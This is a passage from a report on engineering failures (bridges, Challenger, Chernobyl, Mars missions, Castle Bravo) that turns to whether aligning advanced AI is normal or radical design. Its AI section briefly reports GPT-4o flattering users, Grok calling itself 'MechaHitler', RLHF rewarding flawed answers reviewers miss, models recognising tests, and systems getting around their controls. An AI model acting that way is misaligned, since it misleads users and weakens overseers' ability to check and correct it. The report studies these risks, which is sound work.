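| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Motion of the deck in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled |

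The intervals are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. In *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004), Petroski quotes Sibly and Walker's explanation. The engineers had provided the strength that the accepted method called for, but the new bridge behaved in a way that the method did not cover. Over the years, engineers had forgotten the basis of the method and the limits within which it was valid. Sibly and Walker also wondered whether thirty years was long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

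A minor effect can become the main one when a design is scaled up. Suppose a bridge uses a tenth of its strength to hold up its own weight. A bridge of the same material that is four times as large in every dimension weighs 4³ = 64 times as much, but the area of metal carrying that weight is only 4² = 16 times as large. The stress from its own weight is therefore four times as great and takes up 40 per cent of its strength. A bridge ten times the original size would use all its strength to hold itself up, leaving none to carry a train.

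The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its design, but virtually admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to have succeeded. Stephenson's bridge was the longest of its kind, at almost 100 feet. *Invention & Technology* quotes a reporter for *Engineering News* who asked, soon after the Quebec Bridge collapsed, whether any experiment justified applying the rules for ordinary columns to columns as enormous as that bridge's.

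The Tacoma Narrows collapse is the clearest support for the idea that engineers had forgotten something. Roebling's generation stiffened their decks because they had seen the wind destroy bridges. This worked so well that later designers came to think the diagonal cables and deep trusses were unnecessary. The Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide relative to its length. Other new suspension bridges had already begun to move in the wind. The Tacoma bridge collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, and engineers rebuilt it with stiffening trusses.

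### The failure due in 2000

In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to forecast that the next major failure would come in about 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. Designers had originally meant these bridges for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000. The cables had also begun to vibrate unexpectedly in the wind, especially in the rain. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported his forecast as a catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge in or around 2000.

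In 1999 the Passerelle Solferino, a new footbridge in Paris, swayed so much on its opening day that the authorities closed it. The Millennium Bridge in London closed for the same reason in June 2000, three days after opening. People push slightly sideways with each step, and footbridge designers had ignored this force because it had never mattered. On these long, light bridges, a small sway made people fall into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway. The engineers in Paris had tested their bridge with 150 people dancing to a beat, but the test did not reveal the problem. The London bridge reopened in February 2002, after engineers had fitted dampers.

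Petroski counted these closures as the failure due in 2000. They fit the mechanism well but not the forecast, because neither bridge was cable-stayed and neither collapsed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover (2007) that it "might still be in the range". He later excluded it because it fell when connecting plates that were too thin gave way, which was not a new kind of behaviour. A forecast is very hard to refute if the forecaster can wait until after the event to choose the type of bridge, the severity of failure and the year.

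The original pattern has the same weakness. A list of 143 accidents contains many possible series, and anyone looking for regular intervals has a good chance of finding some. Several nineteenth-century suspension bridges that fell in the wind or under marching soldiers are not in the series. The last case is also doubtful, because the pattern is supposed to concern mature types, and the bridge engineer Ian Firth, in *Learning from history*, describes steel box girders as "a relatively new technology" in 1970. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

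The mechanism is more convincing than the timing, but a list of failures can't show how often the mechanism leads to failure. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* gives the danger signs as longer spans, more slender shapes, growing confidence in analysis or a shrinking margin of safety. Most bridges built in a period of progress would show at least one of these signs, and most bridges stand. A fair test would also count the designs that engineers extended without a collapse, including cable-stayed bridges. Petroski worries that engineers don't fully understand the vibrations in these bridges but have become confident that they can always add dampers later. But the record also suggests that they responded to the warnings in time.

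### The shuttle's O-rings

Engineers who see damage repeatedly can also gradually stop treating it as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, should have sealed the joint.

The designers had not intended hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded about 0.05 inches of one ring's 0.28-inch thickness. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, concluded from tests and calculations that a ring with deeper erosion would still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. The damage recurred on later flights, and they accepted it each time.

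The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people in an organisation gradually come to accept what they would at first have considered unsafe. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable because it differed little from the previous one. She rejected the common view that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to schedule.

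Her idea doesn't fit every case, because engineers often learn correctly that a deviation is harmless. The NACA did so with the airplane's long, slow oscillation, but only after measuring the motion and comparing it with how well pilots flew. By contrast, nobody could reliably predict when hot gas would reach the O-rings or how badly it would damage them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, made this objection in an appendix to its report. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep. Feynman replied that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong", because the designers had not meant the rings to erode.

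The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the accident were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a vehicle fails once in every 25 flights on average, its chance of surviving 24 flights is (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 per cent. A perfect record of that length could therefore not support the one-in-100,000 chance of failure that, according to Feynman, NASA's managers quoted.

Those figures apply only if the conditions stayed the same, but the air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, much colder than at any launch before it. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the joint was colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had shown the worst leakage past a ring. However, a flight at 75°F had also shown leakage, so NASA's managers did not accept that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice.

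The engineers had looked mainly at flights with O-ring damage. When the commission included the flights without it, the pattern became much clearer. Only four of the 21 launches in air at 61°F or above had damage, while all three colder launches did. This qualifies Petroski's argument, because the successful flights were informative too, though only once someone compared them with the flights that had damage.

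### When engineers can learn from a failure

Together, these cases suggest five conditions for learning from a failure.

- Engineers have to see it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open for more than two hours while a light on the control panel indicated that it was shut. According to Invention & Technology, the designer had connected the light to the valve's electrical control and not to the valve itself.
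- People have to survive it well enough to try again. Engineers can often arrange this by making the device fail in a test, as they did with the Comet cabin in the tank. Some projects give their designers no such chance.
- They have to be able to find the cause. Feynman criticised NASA for designing the whole shuttle at once, when engineers normally test and correct each component before fixing the design of the whole. A part that fails on its own leaves fewer suspects. More than a century after the Tay Bridge fell, researchers studying enlarged photographs of the wreck argued that fatigue had broken its connections, while the original inquiry had blamed its weakness against the wind.
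- Someone has to report it to the people who design the next one. In the nineteenth century the editors of *Engineering News* thought that a journal devoted only to failures would be the most instructive in engineering, but nobody published it.
- It has to happen again, or engineers have to reproduce it, while they can still use the lesson. The Comet investigators reproduced years of flying within weeks. If a new kind of bridge failure occurs only once in a generation, the engineers who learned from the last one may have retired.

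Meeting these conditions is not always enough. Boilers exploded often and in public, and the Franklin Institute had published a good account of the causes, but most Americans waited decades for effective rules. Owners had to want safer boilers or face a law that required them. The conditions also come from cases that are famous partly because investigators found the cause. Failures that nobody noticed or explained are much less likely to be recorded, so the historical record probably overstates how well engineers learn.

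The British structural engineer Alfred Pugsley proposed giving the chief engineer of a pioneering design a "sparring partner" to criticise it before it could fail. This would be a senior engineer with access to the same information, enough time to study it, and enough standing that the chief could not ignore the criticism. Pugsley also saw that a whole profession could adopt a mistaken doctrine, a danger that a sparring partner might not remove. He blamed the Tacoma Narrows collapse on bridge engineers who had cut themselves off from relevant knowledge in other fields. Another suspension-bridge designer might well have approved the Tacoma deck, but an engineer who had studied how airplane wings vibrate would have had more reason to question it.

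## How have engineers coped when the first full trial had to succeed?

Engineers normally use vicarious trials to find most faults before the direct trial. For some projects, though, they cannot fully reproduce the real conditions in advance, and a failure in the direct trial destroys the device or harms people nearby. In the cases that follow, the outcome depended on how good the theory was, what the engineers had rehearsed, how much margin they had, and whether they could correct a fault once the device was running.

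### Chicago Pile-1

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago set out to produce the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reproduction factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Neutrons escape through the surface, so a small pile of uranium and graphite has a lower factor than a large pile of the same materials.

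The physicists had a sound theory of the chain reaction, but its numerical predictions depended on the purity of their materials. They measured the reproduction factor in smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction, and by July 1942, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic Pile*, they had enough results to choose the full pile's design. They built it in a rackets court in the middle of the campus. The project chose the site after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, though the scientists could not be sure they would be able to control the reaction.

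Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how they avoided starting the reaction by accident. Uranium gives off a few neutrons without any outside cause. Every night the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then calculated

R² / A

where R is the effective radius of the pile in centimetres and A is the activity of the foil in counts per minute. If the reproduction factor of an infinitely large pile were exactly 1, A would grow in proportion to R², and the ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. If the factor were higher, the ratio would fall. It would reach zero at the critical size, at which the reaction sustains itself.

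The ratio was 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 178 at layer 33, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero at about layer 56, where the pile became critical. A line through the readings at layers 29 and 33 reaches zero near layer 47. The early readings therefore predicted criticality too early, which is safer than predicting it too late.

The estimates from the smaller piles were wrong in the other direction. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project, says that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height the most cautious estimates called for. Fermi concluded that the smaller piles had led him to underestimate the reproduction factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. If the group had trusted those estimates and finished the pile without measuring, the reaction could have started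 while they were still stacking graphite.

They also had several ways to stop the chain reaction. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in it, and took them out once a day to take readings. Any one strip was enough to prevent a chain reaction. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in.

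With all the cadmium out, the finished pile had a reproduction factor of about 1.0006. In graphite, a neutron typically causes the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron had acted this quickly, the reaction would have grown by a factor of about 1.0006¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8, every second. It actually doubled about once a minute. Around 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium fission are delayed, appearing seconds or even a minute later. The pile's reproduction factor exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of this share, so the reaction needed the delayed neutrons to grow, and their delay slowed it. When the last strip was one centimetre from its critical position, according to Smyth, the intensity took about four hours to double.

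On 2 December 1942 the physicists let the pile reach about half a watt, and the automatic safety rods shut it down. Ten days later they ran it at about 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. Nobody had run a chain reaction before, but the physicists approached it in small steps and could stop at each one.

### Viking

A landing on Mars can't proceed in small steps like these. When NASA's two Viking landers arrived in 1976, radio signals took about 19 minutes to reach Earth, so each lander had to carry out the whole descent without help from Earth. The Soviet Union had tried several times, and only one of its landers had transmitted from the surface, for well under a minute.

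NASA's engineers had good theories of atmospheric entry and experience landing robotic craft on the Moon. They couldn't reproduce a complete Mars landing on Earth, but they could rehearse parts of it. In 1972 they tested the parachute by using a balloon to lift a vehicle to a height where the air is about as thin as on Mars, then rockets to bring it up to speed.

The Viking engineers knew much less about the ground. Each lander travelled with an orbiter, which could photograph the landing site before the lander descended. NASA had planned to land Viking 1 on 4 July, the 200th anniversary of American independence, but the photographs showed that the site was too rough, so the team chose another and landed on 20 July. Viking 2 landed on 3 September. With two spacecraft, the programme could also have survived the loss of one.

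The Viking team still depended partly on luck. The orbiter's cameras could not show rocks the size of the lander, and Viking 1 came down about eight metres from a boulder roughly two metres wide.

The engineers could also send the landers new software. By November 1982 Viking 1 had worked for more than six years, against a planned 90 days. That month they sent it a change meant to preserve its ageing batteries, and accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake.

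### Mars Observer

NASA launched its next mission to Mars, an orbiter called Mars Observer, in September 1992. To save money, it had planned to slightly modify a proven design for Earth-orbiting satellites. On 21 August 1993, the spacecraft began to pressurise its fuel tanks for the engine firing that would put it into orbit around Mars. The flight team had programmed it to switch off its transmitter first, because there was a very small chance that the shock of opening the valves would damage a radio component, and they never heard from it again.

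The investigators had no wreckage or signals, so they worked by elimination. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), the board considered about 60 possible faults and kept those that the pressurisation could have triggered within the 14 minutes of expected silence. It thought a leak was the most probable cause. The engine used a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Small amounts of oxidiser probably seeped through two valves during the long, cold flight and met fuel in the pipes when the tanks were pressurised, causing a reaction that burst a pipe.

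Laboratory tests supported part of this explanation, suggesting that one or two grams of oxidiser could leak through in eleven months even if both valves worked properly. Calculations showed that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line might be dangerous. But when Air Force researchers mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, most tests produced no pressure surge. The board called its conclusion supported but not proven. A separate board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reached broadly the same view, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

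The valves had been a reasonable choice for the original plan. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, the team originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers postponed this until the spacecraft neared Mars, because other spacecraft had run into trouble after pressurising early. The delay, meant to avoid those earlier failures, exposed the valves for eleven months to conditions that nobody had tested them for.

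NASA's board said that the project had relied too heavily on the record of its hardware, software and procedures on earlier satellites. Engineers had modified many systems so much that this record no longer applied, and they should have retested others for a three-year interplanetary mission. In Vincenti's terms, the managers treated the spacecraft as normal design even though its operating conditions had changed.

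They also had no good way to recover. In September 1993 radio astronomers in the United States and Britain listened for a small separate transmitter on board. JPL had commanded the spacecraft into safe mode, which prevented that transmitter from switching on, so the attempt would almost certainly have failed even if the spacecraft had been intact. The board took this as a sign that JPL did not understand the spacecraft as well as it should have.

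### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was designed to stop transmitting before entering the atmosphere and resume after landing, but nobody heard from it again.

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies a software fault as the probable cause. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect the ground so that the engines would stop. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could make a sensor give a false signal, which the software did not discard. The computer would then have shut down the engines when it began to act on the sensors, 40 metres above the ground. According to Spaceflight Now, the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles per hour.

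The engineers had rehearsed the unfolding of the legs, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so they gave no signals. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) notes that the engineers didn't repeat the test with the correct wiring. An engineer who saw only that the legs had unfolded without a false signal would have wrongly concluded that unfolding them didn't cause one.

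NASA had a second chance to find the fault after it lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September. JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the landing. They listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, then described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts had no remaining concerns. They had identified the right fault but relied on that description instead of testing what the software did.

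The project had to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997. Many developers worked 60 hours a week, and many important technical areas had only one engineer. At the preliminary design review the lander had a mass margin of 15 per cent, but JPL's board thought at least 25 per cent would have been prudent, so engineers had to spend their time saving weight instead of reducing risk.

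JPL's board also checked how well the team had verified each part of the mission. The team had tested most thoroughly where it already had the most experience. The board judged the work adequate for all four functions in the high-speed entry, where the team could draw on Pathfinder and on earlier models of the atmosphere, but for only two of the seven functions it listed for the descent on rocket engines.

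Managers left out a transmitter for sending signals during the descent because it would not help the lander land. JPL's board accepted this reasoning for a single project but not for a programme that meant to keep landing on Mars. Without signals from the descent, nobody could confirm the cause of the loss, and the board could not rule out six other explanations, including a loss of control or a landing site that was too rough.

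### Chernobyl

By 1986 the Soviet Union had run reactors of the Chernobyl type for more than a decade. In the early hours of 26 April, however, the operators brought one of them into a state in which nobody had meant to run it.

This type of reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons. If it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, which sped up the reaction and boiled more water. At low power, other effects were too weak to hold this back reliably. The reactor's second weakness was in its control rods. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. If an operator inserted a rod from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the reaction there sped up for a few seconds before the absorbing part arrived.

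Soviet specialists knew about both problems. Some had described in classified reports how the reactor could run out of control, and physicists saw the effect of the rods in 1983, when they started up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. This was what Constant called a presumptive anomaly. Changing the design would have been expensive, and the authorities relied mainly on a rule that operators keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor. The control panel did not continuously display this number, and the operators did not know how important the rule was.

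The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor's power had fallen too low, and they had pulled out most of the control rods to raise it, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. Most later analyses conclude that the shutdown either set off the surge or made it worse.

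Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Delayed neutrons had given Fermi's group minutes to act, but they can slow a reaction only while its multiplication factor exceeds 1 by less than their share of the neutrons. Once the Chernobyl reactor had passed that point, its power could multiply in a fraction of a second, while the control rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in.

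Engineers later put extra absorbers into the other reactors of this type, changed their rods and raised the required minimum. Those reactors ran for many more years, so a correction was possible. The specialists knew enough to justify it beforehand, but the people who could order it did not think the dangerous state would occur.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it produced 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) traces the error to the designers' belief that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would not react. It did react, and added greatly to the yield. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to the radioactive fallout.

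The bomb's designers knew their calculation left out any contribution from lithium-7, but thought it was too small to matter. Durand had also left out effects he thought were small, but he could check his propeller charts in flight, while the bomb's designers learned the size of their error only from the explosion.

Nielsen contrasts this error with a calculation that physicists got right. In 1946 they examined whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it could not.

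### How the cases compare

| Case | Theory | Rehearsal | Margin | Correction under way | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Sound, with small errors in the numbers | Smaller piles, then daily readings during building | Any one cadmium strip could stop the reaction | Yes, with minutes or hours to act | Worked |
| Viking, 1976 | Good for the descent, poor for the ground | Parachute tests high above the Earth | Two spacecraft, which could wait in orbit | None during descent, new software afterwards | Both landed |
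| Mars Observer, 1993 | Good, but nobody foresaw the probable leak | Earlier satellites, under different conditions | Two valves in series, chosen for a five-day wait | None, with the transmitter off | Lost |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Good, but engineers had not validated some models | A leg test with wrongly wired sensors | Too little in mass, money and staff | None, and no signals during descent | Lost |
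| Chernobyl, 1986 | Specialists understood the danger | None for the state that the reactor reached | About 8 rods, against a minimum of 15 | Emergency shutdown probably worsened the surge | Exploded |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Left out an important reaction | Earlier tests of other devices | Too little distance from inhabited islands | None | 15 megatons instead of 6 |

The two successful teams, Fermi's and Viking's, could check the real conditions before they committed themselves. Fermi's group measured the pile itself as it grew, and the Viking team photographed the landing sites from orbit. Both could also wait or stop without losing anything important. The Mars Polar Lander team could not pause, because their spacecraft went straight into the atmosphere on arrival. Better theory does not explain the successes, since Fermi's estimates were slightly wrong and the Viking team knew little about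 the ground, while the Chernobyl specialists had correctly described the danger.

In two of the cases, the means of correction was part of the problem. The Viking 1 engineers damaged the lander's antenna software with an update, and the Chernobyl operators pressed a shutdown button that probably added to the surge. Engineers who rely on correcting faults later therefore also have to ask what could disable the correction. The Chicago group was better protected, because its strips and safety rods worked separately and either could stop the reaction.

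The NASA team that reviewed Mars Polar Lander made a similar comparison of six missions that NASA had launched since 1996, three of which had succeeded and three failed. Mars Pathfinder and the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor had adequate margins and experienced managers. Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop. Mars Polar Lander and Mars Climate Orbiter together cost about $190 million and carried roughly three times as much science, and the review team thought the two missions needed at least 30 per cent more money.

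Deep Space 1, a mission to test new technology, is the most informative of the six because it started without adequate margins and still succeeded. Its managers could reduce what it had to do and delay the launch by several months. Mars missions have less freedom, because launch opportunities last about a month and come about 26 months apart. Even so, the review team advised teams not to launch if they aren't ready.

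### What so few cases can't show

Three successes in six missions is weak evidence about the odds of success. If each mission had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a group of six would have three or more failures about one time in ten. If each had only a 25 per cent chance, the group would have three or more successes about one time in six. The review team also already knew which missions had failed when it judged their margins, and people tend to look harder for weaknesses in a project that has failed.

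The other cases are even less representative, because people remember them for being dramatic. A useful count would include teams that succeeded with thin margins and careful teams that failed. Viking 1 might have been one of the careful failures if it had landed a few metres away. The causes of the two lost Mars missions are also only probable, so any lesson that depends on the exact fault could be wrong.

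Most of these failures still allowed another attempt. Mars Global Surveyor carried instruments developed for Mars Observer, and in 2008 NASA landed Phoenix, a spacecraft closely related to Mars Polar Lander, after engineers corrected the faults they had found. Neither lost mission was a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use space probes and reactors to argue that controlling superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task, would be a critical try. Among the cases described here, only the question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere clearly had such stakes. The physicists answered it correctly, but one correct calculation is little evidence of how reliable such calculations are. Eight years later,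 the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5.

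## Is aligning advanced AI normal or radical design?

Vincenti's distinction depends on what designers know before they start, so alignment may be normal design for one AI system and radical design for another. Companies already align the language models they sell, with mixed results. They may also have to align systems so capable that their overseers can't reliably check their work. The writers discussed below don't use Vincenti's categories. The two tables that follow are this report's own application of his scheme, so their entries are judgements that readers can dispute.

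### How developers align a language model

Most developers train models in a similar sequence. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of responding to a request. In post-training, developers teach it how to respond by training it on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

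In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's opinions. Reviewers see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the reviewers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, reviewers should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In constitutional AI, a variant from the company Anthropic, an AI model makes many of the comparisons, guided by written principles. For some tasks, such as coding, a program can check and score the result.

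Some companies also publish a specification of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Before a release, they run tests that might measure how often the model helps with a dangerous request or agrees with a user who is wrong.

### The nine questions

| Question | Present language models | Systems that outperform their overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Can designers explain how it will work, and has one worked? | Partly. Feedback changes behaviour, but nobody can explain in detail what it changes inside the network | No agreed explanation. One proposal is to use AI to help people check AI |
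| Do competitors agree on the arrangement? | Largely | No. Some would extend present training, and others want a theory first |
| Do the parts have standard names and known ways of failing? | The training steps do, but most of the network's inner parts don't | The same, with further failures that researchers have predicted |
| Can designers say in numbers what is good enough? | For some behaviour | Only where something other than a person can check the work |
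| Do existing tests still make sense? | Mostly, though a model may recognise a test | Doubtful if the testers can't mark the answers |
| Will it operate in conditions where earlier ones worked? | Roughly, in ordinary conversation, and less so in long unsupervised tasks | No |
| Does science give a reason to expect new trouble? | Yes, because reviewers' approval is an imperfect measure | Yes, but people dispute how strong the reason is |
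| How much depends on the unfamiliar part? | It varies with what the model can access | Possibly everything, if the system can get around its controls |
| Have designers predicted results before a trial? | Average scores better than particular failures | No record |

The overall process of aligning current models looks like normal design. Competing companies follow much the same steps in the same order, and engineers who change employers can take most of that knowledge with them. Work on the inside of the network looks more like radical design. As with the Therac-25's software, most of what a trained network contains has no standard names.

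A published specification doesn't ensure that a model meets it. As *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* points out, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, which clearly violated the company's Model Spec.

Almost every entry in the right-hand column is radical. This is partly by definition, because people who can't check a system's work can't have built a reliable record of it. The column also treats "outperforms its overseers" as a single condition, but a system could outperform its overseers in mathematics and still book flights in a way they can easily check.

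### The six categories

| Vincenti's category | Present language models | Systems that outperform their overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | Pretrain a network on text, then steer it with feedback | In dispute |
| Criteria and specifications | Behaviour specifications, which developers have partly turned into test scores | Aims in words, with no agreed way to measure them |
| Theoretical tools | Formulas for how prediction improves with more data and computing, and little on what a model will pursue | General arguments about goal-seeking systems |
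| Quantitative data | Test results for many models | Results from weaker systems that stand in for stronger ones |
| Practical considerations | Experience with reviewers, data and the ways people misuse models | Guesses based on present models |
| Design instrumentalities | Training and testing procedures, and judgement about when to retrain | Draft procedures for arguing that a system is safe |

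The criteria are the clearest example of how a familiar method can stop working. Gilruth could turn pilots' opinions into a required rate of roll because the pilots had flown the airplanes and could tell good handling from bad. RLHF also turns people's opinions into numbers, so it can stop working when those people can't tell good outputs from bad.

Suppose reviewers compare a sound answer with one that reads better but contains a serious mistake. They choose the sound answer if they notice the mistake, and the other if they don't. If they notice it with probability q, the reward model fits their choices by giving the sound answer an advantage of

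r_sound − r_flawed = ln(q / (1 − q))

When reviewers notice nine mistakes in ten, the sound answer scores about 2.2 points higher than the flawed one. When they notice half, the two score the same. When they notice three in ten, the flawed answer scores about 0.85 points higher, so training makes the model more likely to produce it, even though the developers have not changed any step of the method.

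Real reviewers don't follow such a simple rule. Developers can also raise q by giving reviewers better tools, or avoid the problem when a program can check the answer. The calculation is still a reason to expect trouble, a presumptive anomaly in Constant's sense.

### The case that alignment is radical

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that AI had stopped being a science. He wrote that early researchers wanted a theory of how thinking works and failed to find one. The field then discovered it could get further by training huge networks on huge amounts of data, which produces capable systems without showing how they work. Soares thought the prospects for aligning an AI smarter than people were dim without a science of artificial minds.

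He also described what such a science would look like. Researchers could write small programs by hand for tasks that networks had learned and nobody had known how to program. They could identify a model's strange failures before anyone ran into them. Several teams with these abilities would have competing theories of how AI minds would work at a larger scale. By this standard, Durand and Lesley had only the beginnings of a science of propellers, because they relied on measurement for results they couldn't have calculated.

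Soares also expected that anyone who understood a network well enough to direct it would see how to make it more capable, so alignment would always lag behind capability. He doubted that regulators could tell a real solution from a false one, because they would have no accepted theory for judging companies' claims. One company would point out that its AI rarely says offensive things, and another that its AI had not yet passed a test of its ability to deceive people. He wanted the world to stop building more capable systems altogether, and saw making AI a science again as a fallback.

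Some readers objected that this was like saying aerodynamics stopped being a science once people began to build airplanes. People who agreed with Soares replied that the Wrights understood flight much better than anyone understands language models. Both sides have a point. The Wrights could calculate lift from their own measurements, but they had no adequate theory of stability, and their machines were hard to fly.

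Another reply was that developers may not need to understand a network in such detail, because a theory of its large-scale behaviour might be enough to ensure that it behaves well in new situations. Engineers use theories of this kind, such as control-volume analysis. But that method works because momentum is conserved however the fluid moves inside the control volume, and nobody has shown that a similar law governs a network's goals.

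Soares repeated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* gives that chapter's title as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Alchemists had recipes, equipment and long experience, but they couldn't turn lead into gold because they knew nothing about atomic nuclei. On this view, today's developers have recipes that produce useful behaviour but no idea what it would take to make an AI care about what people want.

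Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, with Elon Musk's plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. His company xAI told its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Musk complained that the problem lay deeper than the instructions, in the underlying model. The supplement argues that this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Developers can make an AI seem friendly in settings like those it was trained in, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is little evidence of what it would pursue once it was far more capable and had new options. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their verdict that such plans "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem".

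The Grok episode is good evidence that instructions alone give weak control over a model, but much weaker evidence that no training method can do better, since it concerns one company's product. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They aren't neutral, because they are defending their own AI company against people who say its work will destroy the world. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies another semi-outsider*, a reader's review, adds that neither author trains or debugs the most advanced models, which matters if much of what developers know is tacit. But developers have commercial reasons to think their methods are adequate.

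Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason in 2021 for treating the problem as unusual. He compared it to curing a disease that has not yet appeared. Medical researchers normally try a treatment, see how it fails and correct it, but alignment researchers had no human-level AI to experiment on. Shimi did not dismiss experiments on existing models, but he thought researchers could not assume the results would apply to human-level AI, and should borrow ways of reasoning from other fields, especially theoretical computer science.

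One of Shimi's examples concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they try hard to raise it. Someone who puts on running shoes only to go running could measure their exercise by counting shoe changes, but if they tried to maximise the count, they could spend the day changing shoes without running. Critics object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed goal for a measure to miss. Shimi answered with a method that computer scientists call reduction. If hitting a fixed target is hard, and hitting a moving one is at least as hard, then hitting a moving one is hard too. He added that people still dispute whether the moving target is harder, but that the reduction at least makes clear what the disagreement is about.

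This kind of reasoning can warn designers of a problem before they encounter it, as the calculation of propeller tip speeds did. But engineers knew the speed of sound, so they could estimate how fast an airplane could fly before its propeller performed worse. Goodhart's law provides no similar estimate of when problems will begin. Shimi's comparison also fits less well than it did in 2021, because researchers can now study some of the feared behaviour in existing models.

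### The case for ordinary engineering

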